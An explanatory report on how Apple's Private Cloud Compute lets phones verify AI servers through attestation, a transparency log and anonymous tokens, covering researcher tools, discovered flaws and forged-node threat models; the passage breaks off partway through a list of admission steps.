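# Apple's Private Cloud Compute: Attestation, the Transparency Log and Whether Outsiders Can Verify Them

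## What does Apple promise about its AI servers, and why is that hard to check?

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features of the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Small models on the device handle the easier requests, and the device sends the rest to PCC, which runs larger models. Many of those requests are ordinary. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested Apple's features on a Mac and found that proofreading and rewriting text stayed on the computer, while summarising text or an email went to PCC. The software makes this choice without telling the user and has no setting that keeps every request on the device.

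Apple announced PCC on 10 June 2024. Its technical overview published that day, *Private Cloud Compute*, promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the data in a request, and that independent researchers can verify this. Researchers have to check separately which software a server runs, what that software does with the data, and whether the machine reporting the software is genuine, because good evidence on one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

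### Why the server has to read the request

Messaging services such as Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's device encrypts a message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. The company cannot read the message and does not need to, because it only delivers it. But a language model computes its answer from the words of the request, so the machine that runs the model needs those words in readable form. PCC encrypts requests as they travel through the network and past Apple's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. A server called a PCC node then decrypts and processes the request, and the user does not control that server.

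Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is still far too slow for a phone assistant. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over eight graphics processors. Even in its fastest set-up, a model with 8 billion parameters took 21.6 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments), before producing any of its answer. Apple instead lets the node read the request and tries to limit what the node can do with it.

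A user who sends readable data to an ordinary cloud service cannot see what happens to it. The operator may say that it keeps no logs, but a later version of its software may start logging by mistake. Apple also warned that an engineer troubleshooting a load balancer may record thousands of requests, and that an administrator with remote access may copy personal data while backing up a failing server. Criminals who steal that administrator's credentials get the same access.

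A company that promises privacy may still expose user data by accident or be ordered by a court to keep it. Jonathan Mortensen, an entrepreneur building a similar service for companies other than Apple, gave an example of each in the 2025 talk on which AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* is based. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek exposed a database with over a million log lines, including chat histories, and a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats users had deleted.

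Better encryption would not have helped in either case. Dittmar and colleagues point out that a node could store every request it receives, and no cryptographic protocol can force it to delete them. Deletion depends on software running on a machine that the user cannot inspect.

### The five requirements

Apple responded with five requirements for the system as a whole:

1. Stateless computation: a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, whether in logs or for debugging.
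2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, and the protection does not depend on any component that Apple cannot constrain and analyse.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no special way into a running node, even during an outage, and cannot create one by loading extra software.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker who breaks into a few nodes cannot steer a chosen person's requests to them. Reaching that person would take an attack on the whole system, which Apple is more likely to notice.
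5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check the guarantees, and can also confirm that the servers in use run the same software that they examined.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary by a security company, describes non-targetability as a design idea new to machine learning. Apple pursues it by removing users' identities from requests. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is authorised without revealing who sent it.

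Much of the rest depends on making actions impossible rather than just forbidding them. Apple built its nodes without a remote shell, the program through which administrators type commands into a distant machine. If Apple had only banned administrators from logging in, the login program would still be there, and someone could break the rule, steal a password or be ordered to use it. Apple also left out debugging tools and any general-purpose logging system, so only log entries and metrics of kinds Apple has specified in advance can leave a node.

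The guarantees differ in strength. A node's storage becomes unreadable at every restart because the Secure Enclave, a separate processor in Apple's chips that holds keys, creates new random encryption keys and does not save the old ones. Between restarts, deletion depends on the program that runs the model, which erases each request's data after completing the request. "Stateless" has also become a less precise description as PCC has taken on more tasks. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded a revised contents list for Apple's Security Guide, the technical manual for PCC. One entry describes an agent for longer conversations "with bounded cross-request state", meaning that a limited amount of information carries over between requests. That is compatible with Apple's promise if the node deletes the information when the conversation ends, but researchers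 now have to check the software for that step.

Apple also requires verifiable transparency, which means that researchers must be able to inspect the system. From outside, a server without a remote shell looks the same as one whose remote shell nobody is using, and a server that deletes requests looks the same as one that keeps them. Without verifiable transparency, outsiders would have to take Apple's word that its servers meet the other four requirements. The software developer Willison (2024), writing the day after the announcement, saw two difficulties in keeping future code changes from breaking privacy and in letting experts confirm that the data centre runs the software they audited.

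### Measurements, signatures and attestation

Apple's method of checking uses a few standard cryptographic tools. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and in practice nobody can find two files that produce the same one. Deleting one comma from a thousand-page document changes its hash completely. A measurement is a hash that identifies an exact piece of software, so if Apple altered one line of a node's operating system, the new version would have a different measurement.

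In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the matching private key. An iPhone can encrypt a request with a node's public key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Digital signatures also use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a text, and anyone with the public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. For example, when Apple signs a software update, an iPhone can detect whether someone else has altered it.

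Attestation combines these tools into a signed, hardware-backed statement of which software a machine is running. A node might send a phone the measurement of its operating system, signed with a key that never leaves the node's security hardware, and the phone would check the signature before sending any personal data. The statement must also cover the node's public encryption key. Otherwise, as AI Engineer explains, a server could present a reassuring attestation and then have the phone encrypt the request for a different recipient.

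### Why attestation needs a public log

Attestation identifies a program but gives no reason to think the program is safe. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes an attack in which a provider, perhaps under pressure from a government, prepares a version of its service that silently forwards conversations to a third party. The provider signs this version as a security update and directs one user's requests to a machine that runs it. The paper notes that the user would find this hard to detect. The attestation is accurate, the signature is valid, and the answers look the same as before.

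These Microsoft researchers propose a public ledger that providers can add entries to but not remove them from. If a user's software accepts only programs on the ledger, a provider that wants to use a malicious program has to record it there under its own signature, where an auditor may find it at any time. This deters misconduct but doesn't prevent it, because a provider can still register bad code and reviewers can miss serious flaws for years. A few organisations can audit the entries on behalf of everyone, which spares individual users a task that almost none of them could perform.

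An auditor also needs the program itself, since a hash cannot be turned back into the file it came from. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system of the same kind, criticizes Google's Private AI Compute because Google has released neither the source code nor a binary (the compiled program that a machine executes), so outsiders can hardly verify its assurances.

Apple made four commitments on this point in June 2024:

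1. to publish the measurements of all code running on PCC in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry without detection;
2. to make the log and the corresponding software images available to researchers;
3. to publish and maintain official tools for analysing that software;
4. to pay rewards for important findings.

Apple tied these commitments to a promise that a customer's device will encrypt a request only to nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log, so a node running unlisted software could not read the request. The user's device performs this check, but the software it uses to do so is also Apple's.

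A software release's presence in the log does not show that outsiders have reviewed it. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Until then, devices can send requests to servers running a release whose measurement is public but whose contents outsiders may not yet be able to read. Publication also does not guarantee that anyone will read them.

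Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the rule for accepting a server as a formula. If B is the server's program, m(B) its measurement and L the log, the client accepts the server when

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

is true, that is, when the attestation is valid and the measurement appears in the log. What B does with the data is no part of the formula. To demonstrate the consequence, Husain and Nguyen built two small image-processing servers on their own equipment and entered both in a simulated log. Across 27 photographs the two servers passed the same checks and returned identical files, byte for byte. One of them also kept about 48 kilobytes of information of the kind used in training a model, and from this Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image it had processed almost exactly.

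That outcome is largely a result of the set-up. The experimenters put the data-keeping program in the log themselves, and the client had no instructions to reject it. In PCC, the two programs would have different measurements and Apple would have to publish both, so a researcher would have a chance to find the fault. The experiment is therefore not evidence that Apple keeps any data. It does show that even when a phone's check works perfectly, someone still has to read the software to find out what it does.

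### From the announcement to Google Cloud

Outsiders had to wait some months for the materials they needed to do that reading. Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, then released the materials to everyone on 24 October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the Security Guide, source code for some key components, and the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools for inspecting PCC software and running it on a Mac. It also listed rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

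On 8 June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres for the first time, running part of it on Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple described its five requirements as "exactly the same" and said that it alone approves the software. It also said that the new servers would gain full protections gradually over a summer preview, so at the start the requirements were partly a target for those machines.

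Apple has also expanded what PCC does. On 15 September 2026, it introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode for photographs whose origin others can verify (Apple, 2026). The phone uploads a digital negative, and PCC develops it into the finished picture (extracts in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). This use prompted Husain and Nguyen's experiment because the node has to handle the raw image unencrypted, as it does the text of a request.

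## How does a device check a server before sending it a request?

Suppose someone asks the Notes app on an iPhone to summarise a long note. Dittmar and colleagues traced this task through Apple's software and found that a background program called generativeexperiencesd receives the request first. If the phone's own models cannot handle the request, generativeexperiencesd passes it to another program, privatecloudcomputed, which checks PCC nodes and sends them requests. The note should stay on the phone until privatecloudcomputed has found a node that passes its checks.

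### What happens when a node starts

The evidence a node can provide depends on how it started. Under Secure Boot, startup begins with code built into the chip, and each stage checks Apple's signature on the next before running it. The node also loads a trust cache, a list of the only programs it will run. Apple signs this list for that specific node, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that it can't be changed later. The node also blocks just-in-time compilation, in which running software creates new executable code. An attacker who copied a spying tool onto a node's disk would still need a flaw that let it run.

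Apple says these restrictions ensure that the attestation includes all code on the node. Apple could sign an unusual list for a single node, but that node would report different measurements, and phones should reject it unless those measurements were in the log.

The Secure Enclave also holds the private key that decrypts requests, and its design prevents anyone from extracting that key. As AI Engineer explains, a machine with a copy of a node's identity key could impersonate the node. On Google Cloud, where the nodes have no Secure Enclave, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from other software on the server. That virtual machine receives no outside input, so an attacker cannot send it a malicious request directly.

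### The rule for sending a request

The phone asks PCC for nodes, and a load balancer offers a small group that is likely to be free. For each one, privatecloudcomputed uses a component called CloudAttestation to examine the evidence. Apple has published source code for both. The phone needs three things from a node:

1. a valid certificate for its keys, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware;
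2. a valid attestation that ties the node's public encryption key to its measurements;
3. measurements that match a software release in the transparency log.

The phone then encrypts the note with a payload key used only for this request. It encrypts, or "wraps", the payload key separately with the public key of each node that passed. Any of those nodes can unwrap the payload key and read the note. Nodes that failed get no wrapped key, and neither do the load balancers and gateways that carry the request, so they can't read the note.

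A client could apply a stricter rule than Apple's, which requires only that a program's hash be in the log. In AI Engineer's sample code, the hash must also be on a list of programs that someone has reviewed. In a 2024 Hacker News discussion with kfreds, a developer of the transparency log Sigsum, a commenter called mike_hearn argued that client software should insist on an outside audit of every version. Most companies refuse because they fear that it would slow their releases, mike_hearn wrote, but Apple might find it easier, since software that only runs a model is small and changes little. The Security Guide's contents list, as ConductAtlas recorded it, now also covers agents, image generation, speech synthesis and the analysis of home security video, so an auditor would have much more to read.

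### How a phone can check the log without downloading it

A transparency log may grow very long, and a phone should not have to download all of it to look for one release. These logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a log for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The aim is similar to Apple's. Browsers would eventually refuse any certificate missing from a log, which would force issuers to record every certificate.

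Here is a generic tree with eight entries. Apple documents its own format in an appendix to the Security Guide.

```
                  root
             /            \
        h1234              h5678
        /    \             /    \
     h12      h34       h56      h78
     / \      / \       / \      / \
   h1   h2  h3   h4   h5   h6  h7   h8
```

In this diagram h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on up to the root. The log's operator signs the root. Suppose a node attests that it runs the release in entry 3. To show that this entry is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The phone then does the following:

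1. It computes h3 from the attested release.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

If the two roots match, the release is in the log, because nobody can in practice find a different entry that leads to the same root. A proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so 20 hashes are enough for 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

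An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log now, but not that older entries are unchanged. If Apple deleted a release from last year, the proof for today's release could still pass. Detecting the deletion requires a consistency proof, which compares an old root with a new one.

Suppose a researcher saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h5678. The researcher combines the saved h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the new root. A match means that the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had replaced entry 3, h3, h34 and h1234 would all have changed, and the operator could not in practice find a value of h5678 that combines with the saved root to produce the new one.

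Apple promises that nobody can remove a release from the log without detection, and its Virtual Research Environment includes a tool for checking the log's consistency. A removal will be detected only if someone has saved old log roots and runs that check.

### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs can pass even when the operator is cheating. The operator of a log with seven entries could prepare two versions of entry 8. It could send researchers a tree where entry 8 is an honest release, and send certain phones a tree where entry 8 is a release that copies users' requests. It would sign both roots. Each tree contains its own entry 8 and is consistent with the previous seven entries, so both proofs pass. This is called a split-view attack, and it would defeat the purpose of the log because nobody who examines software would see the malicious release.

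Laurie noted in an earlier draft of the certificate specification that people can detect this efficiently by comparing their roots. But they need a way to do so that the operator does not control. *Fortress* (2026), a paper on transparency logs, explains that if users' messages to each other pass through the server they are auditing, the server can alter those messages too. It says the usual remedies are a bulletin board that shows everyone the same thing or constant exchanges between users through an outside channel.

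Phones are poorly placed to compare roots with each other, and *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct communication among clients is hard to build and does not scale. It proposes independent witnesses instead. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and a phone accepts a root only if three have signed it. Two conflicting trees would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. The phone can therefore reject a false tree before it sends any data, whereas comparing roots later would reveal the attack only after the data was sent.

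Apple's 2024 and 2026 announcements of PCC describe no outside witnesses for its log. The Sigsum developer kfreds asked for them in October 2024, in a comment on Apple's release of its research tools. For website certificates, Apple depends on logs run by other organisations, and its Certificate Transparency log program forbids a log to present conflicting views of its Merkle tree to different parties. In PCC, Apple writes both the software that goes into the log and the program on the phone that checks it, so an outside witness's signature would add a kind of evidence the system otherwise lacks.

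Two other features of PCC offer some protection against a false tree. The phone requests attestations through a relay that hides its network address, which makes it hard to target one particular person. Users can also view the Apple Intelligence Report, a record on their own devices that contains transparency data about PCC. If Apple showed a false tree to every phone, a researcher could compare the report on an ordinary iPhone with the public log and find a release missing from the log. A false tree sent to a small random share of phones would be much harder to catch, because few users are likely to make that comparison.

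### Settings and files that can change while a node runs

A node's behaviour depends on its programs, its settings and its model weights, the numbers that determine how a language model responds. Apple protects model files with the same mechanism that makes a Mac reject system files without a valid Apple signature. According to ConductAtlas, the Security Guide also describes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets", which means Apple can adjust some settings and deliver some files after a node has started. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the expanded guide to 7 July 2026. One of the guide's appendices lists the programs that read such settings.

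How much this matters depends on what the measured software lets a setting do. If a program had a setting that made it record the text of requests, Apple could turn it on without releasing new code or changing the program's measurement. No setting can make a program record requests if it contains no code for doing so. A researcher can test whether PCC keeps to its ban on privileged runtime access by working out the worst value each setting in the listed programs could take.

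Model files are harder to review. Husain and Nguyen point out that a model's weights can produce complicated behaviour that depends on the input, without the visible branches and commands a reviewer would look for in a program. They want reviewers to examine the whole package: code, weights, configuration, the tools a model can call, what it stores and what it can send out.

### When one node checks another

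Some requests need more than one node. The Security Guide describes an agent that runs on a proxy node and coordinates tools on other PCC nodes. The phone may not know in advance which of those nodes the agent will need. PCC therefore uses transitive trust, in which the phone checks the first node and that node checks the attestations of others on the phone's behalf.

Delegating checks reduces the work in large systems. If every machine checks every other one directly, the number of checks grows with roughly the square of the number of machines, so 100 machines need 9,900 checks. *Careful Whisper* (2025) presents a protocol for other networks in which machines pass on attestation results, and under ideal conditions the work grows only in proportion to the number of machines. PCC's arrangement is simpler in one respect, because the chain starts with a node that the phone itself has checked.

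Delegation makes the phone depend on the proxy node's checking software. If a bug caused the proxy node to accept a server whose software was missing from the log, the contents of the note could reach unlisted software even though the phone's own check had succeeded. Researchers can look for such a bug, since the checking code is part of the release that the proxy node attested. Transitive trust adds little to the danger of an attacker controlling the proxy node, because that node has already decrypted the request and could leak it without involving any other server.

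### Preventing attackers from choosing their victim

The checks so far are meant to keep data away from the wrong software. Apple's fourth requirement, non-targetability, concerns an attacker who has physical access to a node, defeats some of its hardware protections and reads the data it is processing. PCC tries to remove the information such an attacker would need to target a particular user.

The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Jonathan Mortensen, in the talk behind AI Engineer's guide, identified Cloudflare as the relay operator. The relay can see the phone's network address but cannot read the request. Apple's load balancer receives the request without the address and can read only limited information, such as what it needs to find the right model. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load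 balancer to steer requests by network address. Dittmar and colleagues add that this protection holds only while Apple and the relay operator do not share addresses.

Apple still needs to know that a request comes from a device entitled to use the service. An ordinary login would reveal the user, so PCC uses anonymous tokens, in three steps:

1. Apple's Identity Service, which knows who the user is, gives the device a long-lived Token Granting Token.
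2. The device sends this token through the relay to a separate service, which returns a batch of One-Time Tokens. Apple limits how many it hands out at this stage, to prevent abuse.
3. The device attaches a One-Time Token to each request. A gateway checks it before passing the request to a node.

On the phone, a program called networkserviceproxy stores and supplies the tokens. They are meant to be unlinkable because Apple issues them with blind signatures, which let a service sign a number without seeing it. In the basic RSA version, the service has a public key (n, e) and a private exponent d. The device picks a token number m and a secret random number r, and sends

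m × rᵉ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The service raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r mod n. The device then divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method also works with small numbers. Let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the device chooses m = 4 and r = 2. It sends 4 × 2³ = 32, and the service returns 32⁷ mod 33, which is also 32. The device divides this by 2 to get the signature, 16. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that 16³ mod 33 is 4. When the device spends the token, Apple sees 4 and 16. It cannot tell that this is the token it signed as 32, because with r = 7 the same token would have arrived for signing as 19. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's implementation and found that it departs from the design in several places.

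PCC also limits how many nodes can read each request, because the phone wraps the request's key only for the small group of nodes offered by the load balancer. Suppose there were 1,000 nodes, an attacker controlled one of them, and each phone received a group of ten in which every node was equally likely to be included. The compromised node could decrypt about 1% of requests. If phones encrypted every request for all 1,000 nodes, it could decrypt any request that reached it.

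An attacker who also took over the load balancer could put the compromised node in every group. That would expose many users but also leave a pattern. In the same example, an honest load balancer would offer the node for about 10 of every 1,000 requests, while the attacker's would offer it for all 1,000. Apple says this is why its choice of nodes is statistically auditable. A compromised node can still read whatever reaches it by chance, and if the note in the example contains its author's name, the attacker will know whose it is.

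## What can outsiders learn from the software Apple publishes?

The phone's check identifies the software on a node, but researchers have to find out what that software does with a request. Apple gives them the software, some of its source code and a way to run it on a Mac.

### What Apple releases

Apple has promised to publish software images of every production build of PCC, including the operating system, the applications and all other relevant executables. Researchers can hash these files and compare the results with the measurements in the log, so Apple cannot log one program and show them another. For the first time on any Apple platform, the images also include unencrypted copies of iBoot, which starts the operating system, and sepOS, which runs on the Secure Enclave.

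Source code is easier to read than a binary, but Apple has released it only for certain security-critical components. These include the programs that create and check attestations, as well as splunkloggingd, which filters the log entries that may leave a node. Apple intends the code only for security research and verification, according to its description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)*. When Apple released the code, the software developer Saagar Jha pointed out that it is not open source, because the licence allows people to use it for only 90 days.

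The Virtual Research Environment (VRE) starts a PCC release in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a Mac with Apple's own chips. A researcher can modify or debug the software and watch it handle requests sent to demonstration models. According to Apple, programs outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, run just as they do on a real node. Apple adapted the kernel and the startup process for the virtual machine and added a virtual Secure Enclave.

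The Security Guide's contents list, as ConductAtlas recorded it, also describes "shadow tunneling", in which a researcher replaces a node's applications with substitutes that behave as the researcher chooses. For example, a researcher could make a substitute put private text into an error message to test whether the log filter stops it.

Apple also pays for reports of flaws. The largest rewards are for remote attacks. Apple pays less if the attacker needs a privileged network position, meaning control over part of the network that the servers depend on. The "trust boundary" in the table separates the nodes that may read users' data from everything else. Apple has kept the maximum amounts it announced in October 2024:

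| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs the attacker's code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that obtains request data, or sensitive information about requests, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| Access to request data, or other sensitive information about the user, outside the trust boundary, from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
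| Running unattested code from a privileged network position | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration fault | $50,000 |

### Gaps between the published software and the servers

Because Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after logging it, a release used for only a month could be retired before any outsider had read it. Apple could not hide what was in the release by publishing an altered image later, because that image would not match the measurement in the log. But if the release had mishandled users' data, outsiders would find out too late to prevent it.

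Dittmar and colleagues also report that PCC has no reproducible builds, so outsiders can't compile the published source code to check that it matches the binaries. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical binary. If its hash matched that of the logged program, a researcher would know that the source code described what the node runs. PCC's binaries also lack symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, so researchers have to work out each function's purpose from its instructions. The source code helps them decide where to look, but they still have to check their findings against the binary.

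The VRE leaves out much of the real service, including the load balancers, gateways and data-centre network, and its models are for demonstration. A researcher can use it to show that a release contains a flaw, but not to see how Apple has configured its servers or whether anyone has attacked them. Husain and Nguyen add that outsiders cannot load their own programs onto production nodes.

In June 2026, Apple promised to publish all binaries and provide public research tools for PCC on Google Cloud. It also promised access to live nodes in a research mode through the bounty programme. Researchers could then test real hardware, although Apple might configure a research node differently from one that serves users.

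### Experiments on the live service

Dittmar and colleagues studied the real service from the user's side. They used a Mac mini on which they had switched off System Integrity Protection, the feature that normally prevents tampering with Apple's software. They used a tool called Frida to watch and alter running programs, and another tool to record the messages that programs sent each other. They then confirmed their results on a special iPhone 16 for security researchers. Apple's software on both devices used the PCC protocol. They could not have established this by reading the source code, because nobody can match that code to the programs on a phone.

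Dittmar and colleagues also tampered with the tokens that authorise requests. They saved a copy of a One-Time Token, used the token, restored the copy and used it again. The servers accepted the same token between two and five times before rejecting it. They also accepted one Mac's One-Time Tokens together with another Mac's Token Granting Token, although Apple's documentation described a check that would have prevented this.

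The node's published source code contains a check of the signature on the Token Granting Token. But when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, the request still succeeded. A token of all zeros failed, so the node was checking some parts of the token but not the signature.

These flaws affect authorisation, which Apple uses to decide whether a device may use the service, rather than attestation, which the device uses to decide whether to trust a server. Someone who exploited the token flaws might get more computing from Apple than they were entitled to, but could not read another person's request or make a phone trust unlisted software. The researchers had to restore used tokens by hand, so the reuse flaw does not by itself let anyone link an ordinary phone's requests.

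Another finding does affect privacy. A compromised node could recognise several requests as coming from one device, but the tokens would not reveal whose device it was. The number inside each One-Time Token is a hash of the Token Granting Token and a random value called a salt, so anyone who has both tokens and the salt can confirm that the tokens belong together. Apple's source code indicates that the node processing a request receives all three.

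The missing signature check does little harm at present, because Apple included the Token Granting Token in requests to support future measures against abuse. But anyone who relied on the source code would have been wrong about what the servers do. Dittmar and colleagues think the check is present but inactive. A setting might have turned it off, or the published source might differ from the software on the servers, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A similar mismatch in the code that deletes requests would be much more serious. It would also be harder to discover, because a researcher can send a bad token and see whether the server rejects it, but cannot see from outside whether a server has deleted a request.

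The researchers used their chat program to send PCC questions of their choosing and found that its answers did not depend on earlier messages. This is consistent with Apple's promise that nodes keep no user data, but a node that stored every message without using it in later answers would have given the same result.

Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

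### A flaw in the startup software

A researcher using the VRE found a more serious problem, CVE-2026-20685. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies the researcher as Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the flaw to darwin-init, a program that downloads and installs other software when a node starts. It runs with root privileges, the highest level of access on the system. When darwin-init unpacked certain files, it did not properly check where they would go, so a malicious package could place files outside its own folder. Selmanaj used this to send an outside machine the node's telemetry, the measurements and log entries that operators use to monitor a server. In Apple's published source code, the function for validating the configuration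 of these packages was empty. Selmanaj could also test the compiled software in the VRE.

The public descriptions do not establish that anyone could read users' prompts this way. Sentry refers to "inference (and other) telemetry", and Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) describes data linked to the AI requests the server processed. In the official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple wrote only that an attacker "may be able to leak sensitive information". The $150,000 reward does not show whether prompts could be read, because its category covers both request data and other sensitive information about users.

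The flaw affected Apple's production software as well as the research version. MITRE's catalogue lists every release of PCC's server software before 5E290.3 as vulnerable. However, an attacker would have needed a privileged network position. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 and listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 18 May 2026.

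Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because the vulnerable program was part of Apple's own release and the phone would have accepted its measurement. The phone might also have missed an actual attack. Sentry describes an attacker adding files and redirecting data, which could be done without changing Apple's signed programs. The hashes of those programs would then stay the same, and the phone would detect the attack only if the attestation also covered whatever the attacker had changed.

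Apple's release 5E290.3 fixed the flaw by improving the validation of file paths. MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw appeared about ten weeks before Sentry's account of it. The vulnerable releases stay in the transparency log, so a phone that checked only for a log entry would still accept them. To protect users fully, Apple also has to take the old software out of service or make phones reject outdated releases.

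The case supports Apple's decision to open PCC to inspection. Selmanaj, an outsider, found the flaw with publicly available tools, and Apple paid for the report and fixed the software. With an ordinary cloud service, Selmanaj could not have downloaded the server's startup program.

But phones could send requests to vulnerable nodes until Apple fixed them. If the catalogue's range of affected versions is accurate, the software already had the flaw when Apple released its research tools in October 2024, almost 19 months before the entry appeared. Publishing the software gave researchers a chance to find the flaw, but it could not ensure that they would find it quickly, or before an attacker did.

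### Identical output, different behaviour

The startup flaw was a mistake, but Husain and Nguyen simulated a server that was built to keep users' data, alongside one that did not keep it. The two servers returned identical photographs, and the client accepted both because the log contained both measurements. When Husain and Nguyen removed the data-keeping server's measurement from the log, the client rejected that server. The check therefore worked as designed, but it tested only which program each server was running.

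Response time would not have been a reliable way to tell the servers apart either. Across five repetitions, B₁'s median response was between 0 and 2.1 milliseconds slower than B₀'s.

B₁ stored part of a gradient, the set of numbers used in training to adjust a model, rather than image files of the photographs. In the first layer of the small model that Husain and Nguyen used, each neuron multiplies every pixel value x by a weight, then adds up the results and one more number, the bias. If the gradient for the bias is δ, the gradient for a weight is δ × x. Dividing the second by the first gives the pixel value, provided δ is not zero. For example, if δ is 0.5 and the pixel value is 0.6, B₁ stores 0.5 and 0.3, and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 recovers the 0.6.

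A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 such values. At four bytes each, they take up 48 kilobytes, the amount B₁ kept for each photograph. The method is this simple because B₁ stored a separate gradient for each photograph and the model's first layer connected every pixel to every neuron. Other models and training methods may not allow such an exact reconstruction.

A reviewer of the published binaries could catch B₁ by comparing it with B₀ and finding the additional code that computes a gradient and writes it to storage. The reviewer would also have to realise that the gradient amounts to a copy of the photograph. The phone could not make this comparison because it receives only a hash of the program.

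On a real PCC node, B₁ would also have to send the data out before a restart made the storage unreadable. Apple Reference Image, the camera feature that prompted the experiment, already sends some data out. Husain and Nguyen report that, according to Apple's privacy notice, PCC passes sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple. A reviewer would need to confirm that nothing else leaves by the same route.

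Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the photo-processing program only temporary memory. They would disable permanent storage and outgoing connections unless the program needs them and an independent auditor has examined them. Reviewers could then check the few permitted ways to keep or send data, instead of having to recognise every form in which a program might store a photograph.

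## How do outsiders know that the machines are genuine?

Reviewing the published software protects a user only if a real PCC node is running that software. The phone relies on a certificate issued by Apple to establish this.

Any attestation system depends on a root of trust, the hardware or key that all other checks rely on but cannot verify. In PCC's original servers, that root is Apple's own chip. Apple describes how it certifies such a chip in its consumer devices: the Secure Enclave generates an identity key, Apple collects the public half during manufacturing, and Apple's servers issue a certificate for it. Anyone who later checks that certificate is relying on Apple's word that the private half is inside a Secure Enclave.

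### How a false machine could pass every check

Suppose Apple, or someone who controlled its signing keys, wanted to read users' requests. They could do it in four steps:

1. They generate a pair of keys on an ordinary server, where they can copy the private key.
2. They issue a certificate stating that the keys belong to the Secure Enclave of a PCC node.
3. The server signs an attestation that contains its public key and the measurements of an honest release, copied from the transparency log.
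4. The phone finds a valid certificate, a valid signature and a listed release, so it encrypts the request for that server.

Researchers could study the honest release for years without finding the fault, because the server is not running it. Outside witnesses for the log would not help either, since the log is accurate and everyone sees the same one.

Within days of the June 2024 announcement, before Apple had released its research tools, Trail of Bits warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". *OpenPcc* similarly objects that the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. In the 2025 talk behind AI Engineer's guide, Jonathan Mortensen focused on where the keys come from, arguing that attestations would mean little if nodes shared identity keys or if the factory gave every node the same trivial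 private key. The guide presents these failures as hypothetical and does not accuse Apple of either.

There is no public evidence that anyone has forged a PCC node. The flaw Sentry reported was in Apple's genuine software, and the faults Dittmar and colleagues found concerned the tokens that authorise requests. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a forged node could answer requests just as a real one does, leaving an outside researcher no obvious way to notice it.

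Genuine hardware can also leak data, so an accurate certificate does not guarantee that a chip is safe. Trail of Bits pointed to LeftoverLocals, a flaw it had found in graphics processors, including Apple's. The flaw let an attacker whose program shared a processor with someone else's language model read the model's answers. Apple's M2 chips still had the flaw in June 2024.

### How Apple admits a server to PCC

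Apple's answer to the risk of false or altered machines is a long admission procedure. Apple outlined it in 2024, and an audit report by the accounting firm EY (Ernst & Young) describes the later steps in more detail:

1. During manufacturing, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
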